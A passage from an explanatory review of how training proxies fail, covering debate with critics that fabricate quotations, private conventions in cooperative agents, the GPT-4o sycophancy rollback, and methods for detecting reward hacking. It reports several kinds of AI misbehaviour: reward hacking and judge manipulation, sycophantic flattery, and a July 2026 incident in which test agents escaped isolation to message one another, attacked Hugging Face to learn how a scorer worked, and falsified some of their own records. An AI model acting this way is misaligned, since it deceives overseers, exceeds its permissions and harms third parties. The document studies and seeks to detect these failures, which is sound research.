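| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairs, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It helped mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of checking it. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

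Elasky and colleagues propose that developers test for both conditions before relying on debate. The conditions always occurred together in their five pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. As in the reading experiments of 2024, rebuttals added almost nothing. They did help the weakened judge at DeepMind, perhaps because it was less able to check a critique without hearing the other side.

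### Human judges

The judge in all of these training experiments was a model, but the original proposal was about people, who can also learn less from a persuasive model than they think. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate it, without anyone asking the model to deceive. If evaluators can't tell a correct answer to a hard question from a merely plausible one, they will reward both, and the plausible one is often easier to produce.

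Arnesen and colleagues designed their consultancy experiment as a simplified version of this problem, with a model in place of the human evaluator. Their consultants became more convincing without making the judge more accurate, as one would expect from Wen and colleagues' result. Kenton and colleagues' unopposed Alice is a more extreme case, since she convinced the judge more often while her accuracy fell. Debate reduced the problem in both experiments, which is a reason to test it with people, though the results could differ. Some of the tricks that worked on these judges, such as writing comments in the judge's own voice, would probably not fool a person, but a confident tone or an invented quotation that is tedious to check might.

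Studies with human judges have so far not trained the debaters, and the results are mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer difficult reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that longer debates between skilled human debaters helped more than a single human consultant did. They found no such benefit when GPT-4 debated.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

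Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's dishonesty mostly doesn't matter, because developers would deploy only Alice's first answer and Bob is there to improve it. They compare him to a lawyer who argues one side as forcefully as possible, whether or not the client is guilty. An answer that survives such an attack has passed a harder test than one that faced only fair criticism. The misaligned prompts provide some support for this, because Alice reached about the same peak accuracy against a Bob who kept making up errors. The experiment by Wells and colleagues also provides some support, because answers improved while the critic became less honest.

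But if the critic lies too much, the training signal gets worse. In the runs without a word limit, Bob won whether Alice was right or wrong, and her accuracy collapsed. The limit restored the signal, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. The judge may then miss the kind of flaw that debate should expose. This could matter more for a long piece of research or a large program than for a competition problem with a single numerical answer.

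Alice and Bob are also less separate than the comparison with a lawyer suggests, because both are the same model. Each time Bob wins with a fabricated quotation, training adjusts the parameters that also produce Alice's answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want accurate rewards mainly because a model rewarded for cheating in one situation may become more likely to cheat in others. The same concern applies to rewarding the model for lying as Bob. Alice's scores on mathematics problems would not reveal such an effect. Training the critic as a separate model would avoid the risk, but Kenton and colleagues note that it would double the memory needed.

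A lying critic matters most if anyone wants to use debate after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that developers could sometimes run a full debate on a deployed model's work to catch bad behaviour. The judge would then have to rely on a critic that had learned to object to everything. Irving and colleagues' argument for trusting the winner would also no longer apply, because it depends on the outcome they hoped for, in which both debaters do best by telling the truth.

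## Evidence from cooperative games and from systems in use

Debaters earn their reward by opposing each other, but many agents have to work with a partner. In games, researchers can measure exactly how well a pair does, then replace one partner and measure again.

### An agent that learned to follow its partner

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It gained points for its own correct visits and lost points for wrong ones, and it did not share a reward with its partner. The partner was an "expert", a scripted bot that always took the correct route and sometimes disappeared partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the expert and then repeat the route from memory.

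Suppose the correct order is red, blue, yellow, and each correct visit earns 1 point. An agent that finds the order itself earns 3 points. An agent that copies its expert partner also earns 3, because the expert follows the correct order. The expert never made a mistake, so the reward did not favour either habit when the expert was present. Copying also spared the agent from finding the order by trial and error.

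With the unreliable partner, or "anti-expert", the agent did far worse than one that moves at random or does nothing, either of which usually scores 0 or 1. It could have detected the problem from its past rewards, which were among its inputs. Its skill made the result worse, because it steered efficiently around obstacles to reach the wrong spheres. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it just got stuck near the top of the map.

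The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners. Shah and colleagues found that more variety helped in another game, where agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also experienced the game without monsters and did not have this problem. But designers have to anticipate which kinds of variety will matter. For example, training with an anti-expert might teach an agent to ignore partners that are always wrong, but not partners that are wrong only on difficult questions.

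This is one agent in a simulated world, so it cannot explain why language models defer to a majority.

### Conventions that only training partners share

Agents that do share a reward can fail differently. In self-play, an agent and its copy can settle on any private code that raises their shared score. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied how such an agent performs with a partner from a separate training run.

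In one simple game, two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two players that train together can settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But players from separate training runs will probably have settled on different levers. If each chooses among the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever, which they can recognise because its value is unique, but players trained through self-play avoid it because it is worth less.

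Hu and colleagues' method, *Other-Play*, prevents training partners from relying on arbitrary labels. In the lever game, it shuffles the nine equal levers separately for each player in every round. Two players who both choose "lever 3" then pick the same lever only one time in nine, but both can still recognise the 0.9 lever. Agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever with both their training partners and new partners.

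They then tested the method on Hanabi, a card game in which players build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a perfect score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they can give a limited number of hints, such as telling a partner which of their cards are blue. A pair that trains together can give these hints a second meaning. One agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

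For each training method, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each, and paired them in every combination. The table shows average scores out of 25. In *card prediction*, an agent also learns to predict whether each of its cards is safe to play or discard.

| Training method | With training partner | With independently trained partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
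| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play, Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents' scores differ by less than 0.2 points with training partners but by almost 20 with other partners. A developer who looked only at training scores could not have told which agents could play with anyone else. The training score accurately measures how well two particular agents play together, but it is a very poor proxy for the ability to cooperate.

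In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the five colours separately for each agent. If one agent hints "blue", its partner sees one of the five colours at random, so a code based on blue works only a fifth of the time. The shuffle preserves the literal information that certain cards share a colour, but it also preserves codes that don't depend on which colour is hinted. One agent trained with Other-Play used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which helps explain why Other-Play alone scored only 15.32.

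Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. People averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained with Other-Play and card prediction, and 9.15 with a published self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with versions of itself that differed only in their random seed, so success with separately trained partners from the same method does not guarantee success with people. Hu and colleagues describe pairing separately trained agents as an easily run proxy, and they consider a high score on it necessary but not sufficient for playing well with people.

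Other-Play needs a list of the game's *symmetries*, the ways to swap labels without affecting play. This list is easy to write for card colours, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding symmetries is computationally hard in general. They used *k-level reasoning*, in which each level of agent learns to play well with the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this without success, but Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got competitive results with unfamiliar partners, with no list of symmetries.

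In most of this research, "independently trained" means that one team ran the same program with different random seeds. Separate companies would write separate programs, which might differ in ways that matter. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this by making 22 versions of an Other-Play program, varying details such as the network design and learning rate schedule. They discarded 11 that played badly even with their training partners. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This supports the usual test of pairing agents trained with different seeds, but only for one training method in one game, Yokai, and one team wrote all the versions.

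### Language models as partners

Language models usually have not trained together on the games they play, so they have had no chance to develop a private code. They have also learned from much of the same text, which might give them shared conventions.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 language models play Hanabi in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, well below the 24 that agents reach through self-play. But mixing models lowered scores much less than mixing trained agents had. In one set-up, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams of o4-mini with one Grok 3 Mini scored in between. When the Grok agent took only a fifth of the turns, the score rose by about 1.7 points. Ramesh and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because they mixed only one pair of models.

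A 4-billion-parameter model trained on a language model's ratings of possible moves improved its Hanabi score by 7.5 points, to within about 3 points of o4-mini. In another cooperative game, in which ten agents choose numbers that must add up to a hidden target, its teams won 73% of games instead of 61%, and a repeat gave nearly the same gain. The reward was a proxy, based on a model's rating of each move instead of the final score, yet the final score improved. The ratings were fixed before training, as were the labels in the more stable majority-vote experiments.

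Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found more serious failures in simpler games. In one, Alice can see whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. Alice can signal to Bob by turning a light on or off, which uses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

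Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. If Alice uses the light and Bob reads it correctly with probability *q*, the pair averages 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10. This is more than 5 only when *q* is above 0.75. With no agreed meaning for the light, *q* is about 0.5 and the average is about zero, so Alice should remove the wall.

Many models used the light instead. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning had an inherent advantage but still chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the "natural convention". Gemini could coordinate with a copy of itself because it chose the same meaning every time, so a test with copies would have made it look like a good partner, as with self-play in Hanabi.

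GPT-5.2 could not reliably coordinate even with itself. As Alice, it normally removed the wall in about 75% of trials, but in only about 5% when the researchers told it that Bob was an identical copy. In the other trials with that prompt, it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. The prompt seems to have made the model more confident that it and Bob shared a convention, without giving them one.

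Hayler and colleagues report high failure rates in seven of nine games for both GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. More capable models were not reliably better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall almost every time, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. In another experiment, models wrote programs to play a game in which one lever was worth slightly more (1.01 points) and another had a big red arrow. Either lever would have worked as a meeting point. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-scoring lever, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

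Background knowledge from text can also help. In a game with a similar structure, separately written programs achieved almost perfect scores by matching letters and numbers in order. But such conventions depend on wording. For example, alphabetical order puts *cat* before *dog* in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German.

These results are compatible with those of Ramesh and colleagues. A Hanabi hint always gives a partner true information about the cards, so two models can score reasonably well without a private code, whereas the light means nothing until the players agree on a meaning. Hayler and colleagues also tried a small version of Hanabi, and most of its failures came from mismatched assumptions. For example, the player who received a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, but the player who gave it did not.

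The researchers then gave every agent the same short written principle of avoiding arbitrary conventions. In the animal game, the agents now consistently removed the wall. Failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where the agents could have built a convention during play, the principle made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

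None of these language-model experiments trained a team on a shared reward, but a Stanford course project did. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park trained three language-model agents to write programs together, with a weaker model's score as the reward. On new problems, teams that shared this score averaged 0.75 from the weaker model but passed the real tests only 50% of the time. The design is too limited to show that teamwork makes reward hacking worse. It used only 50 new problems, and although the gap between score and pass rate was smaller for a single agent, the difference was within the margin of error. The gap also wasn't measured before training, so it isn't clear how much of it came from training in either case.

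### User approval and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, three days after completing the release. The update had made the model excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

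OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. A thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the models' tendency to agree with users.

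OpenAI's standard tests of the model looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured excessive agreement. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users had liked it.

The trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on user approval. A model that gains approval by agreeing with people will score well on both. The panel of evaluators in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment failed similarly because all its members overrated confident language. The expert testers' doubts deserved more attention than their number alone would justify, because they came from a different kind of judgement.

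This case shows that a proxy can look good while a widely used product gets worse. It is much weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings were the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them, and it does not report doing so.

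We also can't tell from this case how often this happens. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024 and withdrew one of them, but that isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. People noticed this problem because it was obvious, and a milder shift towards agreement could have stayed in the product.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

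OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. METR judged that their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, not to steal its answers.

The designers used the scorer's verdict as a proxy for the agents' skill. Many of the agents involved had received unsolvable tasks by mistake. For them, the verdict could not measure skill from the outset, because no honest work could earn a passing score. They had a common interest in finding another way to pass, and together they achieved things that METR thinks none could have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent part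 of their effort on defeating a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented.

Cooperation made these agents better at pursuing a score, whereas debate training is meant to make agents expose one another's tricks. But the incident does not show that rewarding cooperation causes such behaviour. It happened during an evaluation, and the agents probably learned to value a passing score so highly in earlier training. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, and its report does not trace the behaviour to a particular reward.

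The investigators had unusually good access, including about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. Three people could not read all the material, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the records they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

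The numbers do not establish a general rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most did not join the exchange that METR studied. But the agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks, so a set of tasks with fewer mistakes might have produced a much smaller incident or none.

### Whether developers reward agents for agreeing

The GPT-4o update involved user approval, and the July incident involved an automatic score. Neither OpenAI's accounts of the update nor METR's report identifies a deployed system that a developer trained to agree with other agents. In its 2025 account, OpenAI says that when choosing reward signals it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The list does not include agreement between agents, but it ends with "and so on",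 so it does not rule out that signal.

The closest example is the reward model that Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained for a version of Anthropic's Claude. But their training signal was consistency among one model's own labels, not agreement between separate agents, and the experiment does not show that Anthropic used the reward model in a released product.

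## Methods for detecting that a proxy and its goal have come apart

OpenAI's release tests missed the GPT-4o update's excessive agreement because none of them measured it. To detect that a proxy no longer tracks its goal, a developer has to measure something other than the proxy. The most direct check is to compare a model's answers with trusted ones, but trusted answers are expensive and sometimes don't exist, so researchers have also looked for warning signs in what models write, how they react to deliberate changes, and how they reason.

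### Comparing verdicts with trusted answers

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues define the *proxy gap* as an output's true value minus its proxy value. Suppose that early in training, a judge reads 100 solutions to mathematics problems, and a developer knows that 70 are correct. The judge accepts 60 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones. The average gap is zero, even though 20 of the verdicts are wrong, because the 10 correct solutions the judge rejected cancel out the 10 wrong ones it accepted.

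Kenton and colleagues used a measure in which they don't cancel, the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

- TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts.
- TN is the number of wrong solutions that it rejects.
- FP is the number of wrong solutions that it accepts.
- FN is the number of correct solutions that it rejects.

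The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The table continues the example to a later stage of training.

| | Early | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct solutions | 70 | 65 |
| Correct solutions that the judge accepts | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong solutions that the judge accepts | 10 of 30 | 30 of 35 |
| All solutions that the judge accepts | 70 | 94 |
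| MCC | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The early value is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10)/√(70 × 70 × 30 × 30) = 1,100/2,100, or about 0.52. The later value is (64 × 5 − 30 × 1)/√(94 × 65 × 35 × 6) ≈ 290/1,133, or about 0.26. A developer who saw only the acceptance rate rise from 70% to 94% would think the model had improved, although its accuracy had fallen from 70% to 65%.

Kenton and colleagues use a falling MCC as their working definition of reward hacking, but the MCC also falls when a critic pressures the judge into rejecting good work. In the earlier example where the judge came to accept only 30% of correct solutions, the MCC drops from 0.50 to 0.23, although the proposer could still learn. A fall in the MCC means the verdicts have become less informative, but the answers may still be improving.

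The MCC can even fall because the model has improved. If a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, its MCC is 0.70 when half the solutions are correct and 0.56 when 90% are. The two acceptance rates are therefore worth reporting separately. In the table, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions rises from 33% to 86%, which a change in the number of correct solutions can't explain.

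How fast the MCC falls may matter more than its level. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge and added a third turn to the two-turn debate, the MCC started lower but fell about as fast, and accuracy ended up nearly as high. Their answer key covered only final answers, so a right answer reached by faulty reasoning counted as correct.

For majority voting, He et al. measure *reward accuracy*, the share of samples that received the reward they should have. Suppose four of ten samples answer 17 and win the vote, one gives the right answer, 23, and the other five give five different wrong answers. Those five rightly earn nothing, so reward accuracy is 50% although the voted label is wrong. If training then leads all ten samples to answer 17, reward accuracy falls to zero. *Label accuracy*, the share of questions on which the voted answer is right, would not change, because the vote on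 this question was already wrong.

### How many answers to check

A small set of trusted answers can easily miss a moderate decline. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 65% between two *checkpoints* (saved versions of a model), and a developer checks 400 answers at each, using different questions. The standard error of the measured change is

√(0.70 × 0.30/400 + 0.65 × 0.35/400) = 0.033,

or 3.3 percentage points. The result could plausibly be anything from a fall of 11.5 points to a rise of 1.5. A standard statistical test at the 5% level would detect the fall only about a third of the time. With 1,600 answers per checkpoint, the standard error is half as large, and the test would detect the fall about 86% of the time.

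Asking the same questions at both checkpoints removes the noise caused by differences in difficulty between question sets. If 10% of the questions go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, a test with 400 questions would detect the fall in accuracy about 74% of the time. Repeating the same questions adds less information than asking the same number of new ones. Sixteen attempts at each of 100 questions produce 1,600 answers, but if the correlation between attempts at one question is 0.5, they are equivalent to only 1,600/(1 + 15 × 0.5), or about 188, independent answers.

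A steep collapse is much easier to detect than a small decline. Shafayat and colleagues found a good point to stop training with only about 174 labelled problems. Some common tests have far too few problems to detect smaller changes. AIME 2024 has only 30, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points, and averaging over many attempts doesn't add new problems.

### Signs that need no answer key

A common check in machine learning compares a model's score on its training questions with its score on new ones. A large difference suggests the model has memorised the training set. This check works poorly against judge hacking, because tricks that fool the judge tend to carry over to new questions. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the difference was much smaller with a judge's reward than with true answers, so a developer relying on it would have trusted the wrong run.

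Agreement itself is easy to track. Yang and colleagues use the *majority ratio*:

r = n / N

where n is the number of samples that give the most common answer and N is the number of samples for that question. The calculation costs almost nothing, because majority-vote training produces the samples anyway. But small samples exaggerate agreement. When a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the ratio averages 0.64 with eight samples and 0.55 with 64, so comparisons need the same N throughout.

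A rising ratio is ambiguous because a model that is learning the correct answers also becomes more consistent. Yang and colleagues found that the ratio rose faster under majority voting than under training on true answers, with no matching gain in accuracy, but they had to run both to see this. Two experiments by He and colleagues, each with 32 training questions, show the ambiguity more clearly. Agreement approached its maximum in both, so nobody could have told from the agreement curves that the model's answers to those questions remained largely correct in one experiment while the voted labels ended up all wrong in the other.

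Comparing agreement on the same question with agreement across unrelated questions is more informative than measuring same-question agreement alone. Before a collapse, two samples might match 80% of the time on the same question and 2% of the time on different ones, a difference of 78 points. If the model starts answering 0 to everything, both rates reach 100% and the difference disappears. Dasgupta and Ghosh used the same subtraction to pay people for informative reports. The comparison needs no extra samples.

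The comparison detects a model whose answers no longer depend on the question, but it misses one that confidently gives a different wrong answer to each question. It would also miss Ding's networks that split the questions evenly by an irrelevant rule, because their answers still varied from question to question. On yes-or-no tests the difference is smaller to begin with, since unrelated questions often have the same answer.

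Changes in the text can also be a warning. In Kenton and colleagues' run without a critic, the judge's explanations became much shorter. The judge was frozen, so the change must have come from the solutions it was reading. Average word count is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence. When the researchers weakened the judge, its replies became shorter in every version of the experiment, including the three-turn debate, where accuracy held up well. Shorter explanations might also mean that the solutions have become easier to follow.

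Token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next word, is similarly hard to interpret. A sudden drop may look like a warning, because majority-vote training lowers entropy faster than training on true answers does. But when He and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models, the untuned models collapsed sooner than the fine-tuned ones despite starting with higher entropy.

### The Model Collapse Step

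He et al. also use the collapse to test the model. They train it on its own majority votes and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, which they call the *Model Collapse Step*. By then, nearly every sample is either a wrong answer that earns a reward or a right answer that doesn't.

The training step at which a model collapses helps predict how much it would gain from ordinary training on true answers. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more. The step was a better predictor than a common alternative, which compares how often a model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts with how often it succeeds in one. The alternative is also misleading on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses 256 times will almost certainly pick the right option at least once.

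The test uses fewer tokens than full training. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven models failed after 14 to 195 steps, for a total of 662 steps and about 1.19 billion tokens. He et al. estimate that fully training all seven would take about 6.66 billion tokens.

He and colleagues state that the test needs no true answers, but this holds only for the training. Their formula for reward accuracy compares each reward with the one the true answer would give. Someone without an answer key would have to use another sign of collapse, such as the same answer appearing across unrelated questions, and He and colleagues did not test whether that would predict gains equally well. The 1% threshold can help a developer choose a model before training, but by the time a real run reaches it, the model is already badly damaged.

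### Changing a partner, a message or a judge

Instead of only observing agents, a researcher can change one part of the system and see what happens. For cooperating agents, the simplest change is to replace the partner and calculate

partner gap = average score with training partners − average score with new partners

The Hanabi agents trained by self-play alone scored 23.97 out of a possible 25 with their training partners but 2.52 with separately trained ones, a gap of about 21 points. A large gap suggests that the agents rely on private conventions. But the new partner might just play badly, so testers should first check that it scores well with its own training partner. The test needs several separate training runs, which is expensive for large models. It also misses habits that all the separately trained agents share.

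Kenton and colleagues test debaters without extra training by matching Alices and Bobs from different stages of the training run. If later versions of Alice beat the same Bob more often, Alice is still getting better at winning. The test does not distinguish better mathematics from better tricks, since both win debates.

A second kind of change is to remove or replace a message. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages contain information about what it has seen or will do, from *positive listening*, where messages change what the receiver does. In the game where Alice uses a light to tell Bob about an animal, she might turn it on for every cat and off for every dog. Her signal is then fully informative, but if Bob guesses "cat" whatever the light does, there is no positive listening.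 A researcher who checked only whether the light matched the animal would wrongly conclude that the pair was communicating.

To measure listening, the researcher sets the light independently of the animal and records Bob's guesses. The influence of the message is the mutual information between message *m* and action *a*:

influence = Σ P(*m*, *a*) × ln[P(*m*, *a*) / (P(*m*) × P(*a*))]

The sum covers every combination of message and action. If the light is on half the time, and Bob guesses "cat" 90% of the time when it is on and 10% of the time when it is off, the influence is 0.37 nats. The maximum is 0.69, and the influence is 0 if Bob ignores the light. Lowe and colleagues found agents in simple games whose messages predicted their own next moves but had almost no effect on their partners. Each agent used the same network to produce its messages and its moves, so the two could be related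 even if its partner ignored the messages.

An agent that has always received a message may behave strangely when it gets a blank instead, so a message from another game is often a better replacement. Bertalanič and Fortuna did something similar with language models by giving agents reasoning about unrelated problems. Their agents often followed the majority without becoming more accurate, which shows that other agents' messages can influence an agent without improving its answers.

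The third change is to show the same solutions to a stronger judge. At the later stage in the table, the weak judge accepts 94 of 100 solutions. If a stronger judge accepts only 68, and the difference between the two judges was small at the start of training, the model has probably learned to exploit the weak judge. The stronger judge can be slow and expensive because it only needs to read a sample. Arnesen and colleagues used their second judge in a similar way.

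This method requires a stronger judge, which may not exist for the most capable models. It also works only if the two judges make different mistakes. If both overrate a confident tone, they will accept the same bad solutions, and the gap will stay small. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model could hack even the larger reward model, which is a reason not to treat a stronger judge as ground truth.

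### Comparing the reasons behind an agreement

Agents can agree on an answer for reasons that can't all be true. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) give the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible explanations of how it works. Their measure, Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment (CARA), covers only the agents that chose the winning answer.

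A program splits each agent's reasoning into steps and compares every step with every step of another agent. If a separate language model finds that two steps contradict each other, the pair scores −1. Otherwise the score is the *cosine similarity* of the two steps, which is close to 1 when their meanings are close. Each step keeps its best score, and the result for agents i and j is

CARA(i, j) = ½ × (average best score of i's steps + average best score of j's steps)

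The program then adds 1 and divides by 2, so that the final value lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose two agents write two steps each. The first agent's opening step scores 0.9 and 0.6 against the other's two steps, and its second step scores 0.5 and −1, where −1 is a contradiction. The best scores are 0.9 and 0.5 for the first agent's steps and 0.9 and 0.6 for the second agent's. They average 0.725, or 0.86 after rescaling. The contradiction doesn't affect the result because both contradicting steps have a better match elsewhere. Wang and Yang also report a contradiction rate, but their formula, as written, counts a step only if it contradicts everything the other agent wrote.

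They applied these measures to three agents running Qwen 2.5 72B, before and after one round of discussion, on about 500 questions from each of two medical tests. Accuracy hardly changed, but contradictions fell from 10.4% to 3.5% on one test and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the other. Average similarity also fell, from 0.801 to 0.787 and from 0.801 to 0.769, so the agents shared less of their reasoning even though they contradicted each other less.

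The drop in contradictions is less certain than it looks. After discussion, about 15% of the questions had no majority answer, so the measures excluded them. When Wang and Yang gave those questions the worst possible value, the contradiction rate was higher than among agents that had only voted.

CARA takes little compute to run because it works on text the agents have already written and uses two fairly small models. But it measures whether the agents' reasons match, not whether they are correct, so agents that share a misconception can score very well. When Wang and Yang made the agents state each claim with a named medical fact and respond to one another's claims, similarity rose to about 0.91 on both tests, while accuracy fell by 2.4 points (which could be due to chance). On 50 pairs of answers, the score also correlated at only 0.26 with the ratings of three medically trained people.

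A low similarity score isn't necessarily bad. The original argument for majority voting was that a correct answer can often be reached in several valid ways, so agreement between different lines of reasoning should increase trust. Direct contradictions are a better warning than low similarity. For the collapsed models that worked out 68.4 grams and then answered 0, it would be enough just to compare each final answer with the result of the reasoning above it.

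### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needed

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a method based on the idea that a shortcut usually takes less work than solving the problem. TRACE cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records how often the answer would earn the reward. The score is the area under the curve of this success rate against the share of the reasoning kept.

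The table gives a made-up example of two models with the same final success rate.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model that solves the problems | 10% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 95% | 0.46 |
| Model that uses a shortcut | 60% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.89 |

The second model could earn the reward almost from the start, so most of its reasoning did little to produce the answer. TRACE can detect this even when the reasoning looks innocent, and it needs the reward but not the true answers to do so. In tests on mathematics and programming tasks with known loopholes, it did better than models that read the reasoning and looked for cheating.

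A model that has memorised the answer, or can easily answer the question, also has a large area. A developer therefore needs a baseline, such as the same model before training, but even then, a rise could come from real improvement. The method would probably miss a trick that takes as much work as an honest solution. It also takes a fair amount of compute, because the model has to answer each question several times at every cut.

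Monitoring written reasoning directly is cheaper, but reports in 2026 suggest that it is becoming less reliable.

### Refusing to act on a unanimous answer

The methods described so far detect problems across many answers, but a user often has to decide whether to trust a single answer. Wang and colleagues, who measured how often three different models settled on a wrong answer, also tested a rule for refusing to act on some unanimous answers. The rule uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers instead of just one.

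Each model gives a probability for every option, and a program averages the three. The developer first does this for *n* calibration questions with known answers. Each question gets a score of 1 minus the average probability of its correct option, so a high score means that the models thought the truth unlikely. For a target error rate α, the threshold *q* is the score in position

(*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

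when the scores are in increasing order. For a new question, the set contains every option with an average probability of at least 1 − *q*. The system acts if exactly one option remains and otherwise refers the question to a person.

With 99 calibration questions and α at 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.96, every option with a probability of at least 4% stays in the set. Suppose all three models choose option A, which has an average probability of 90%, while B has 6% and every other option has less than 4%. The set then contains both A and B, so the system doesn't act even though the models agree.

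If the new question comes from the same mix as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that the score is no higher than the threshold, in which case the set contains the correct answer. This holds even if the models' probabilities are inaccurate.

The guarantee applies to all the sets together, not separately to those with only one option. Out of 100 questions, a system might act on the 20 whose sets have one option and get 5 wrong, while the other 80 sets all contain the right answer. The guarantee holds because 95 of the 100 sets contain the right answer, but a quarter of the system's actions were mistakes.

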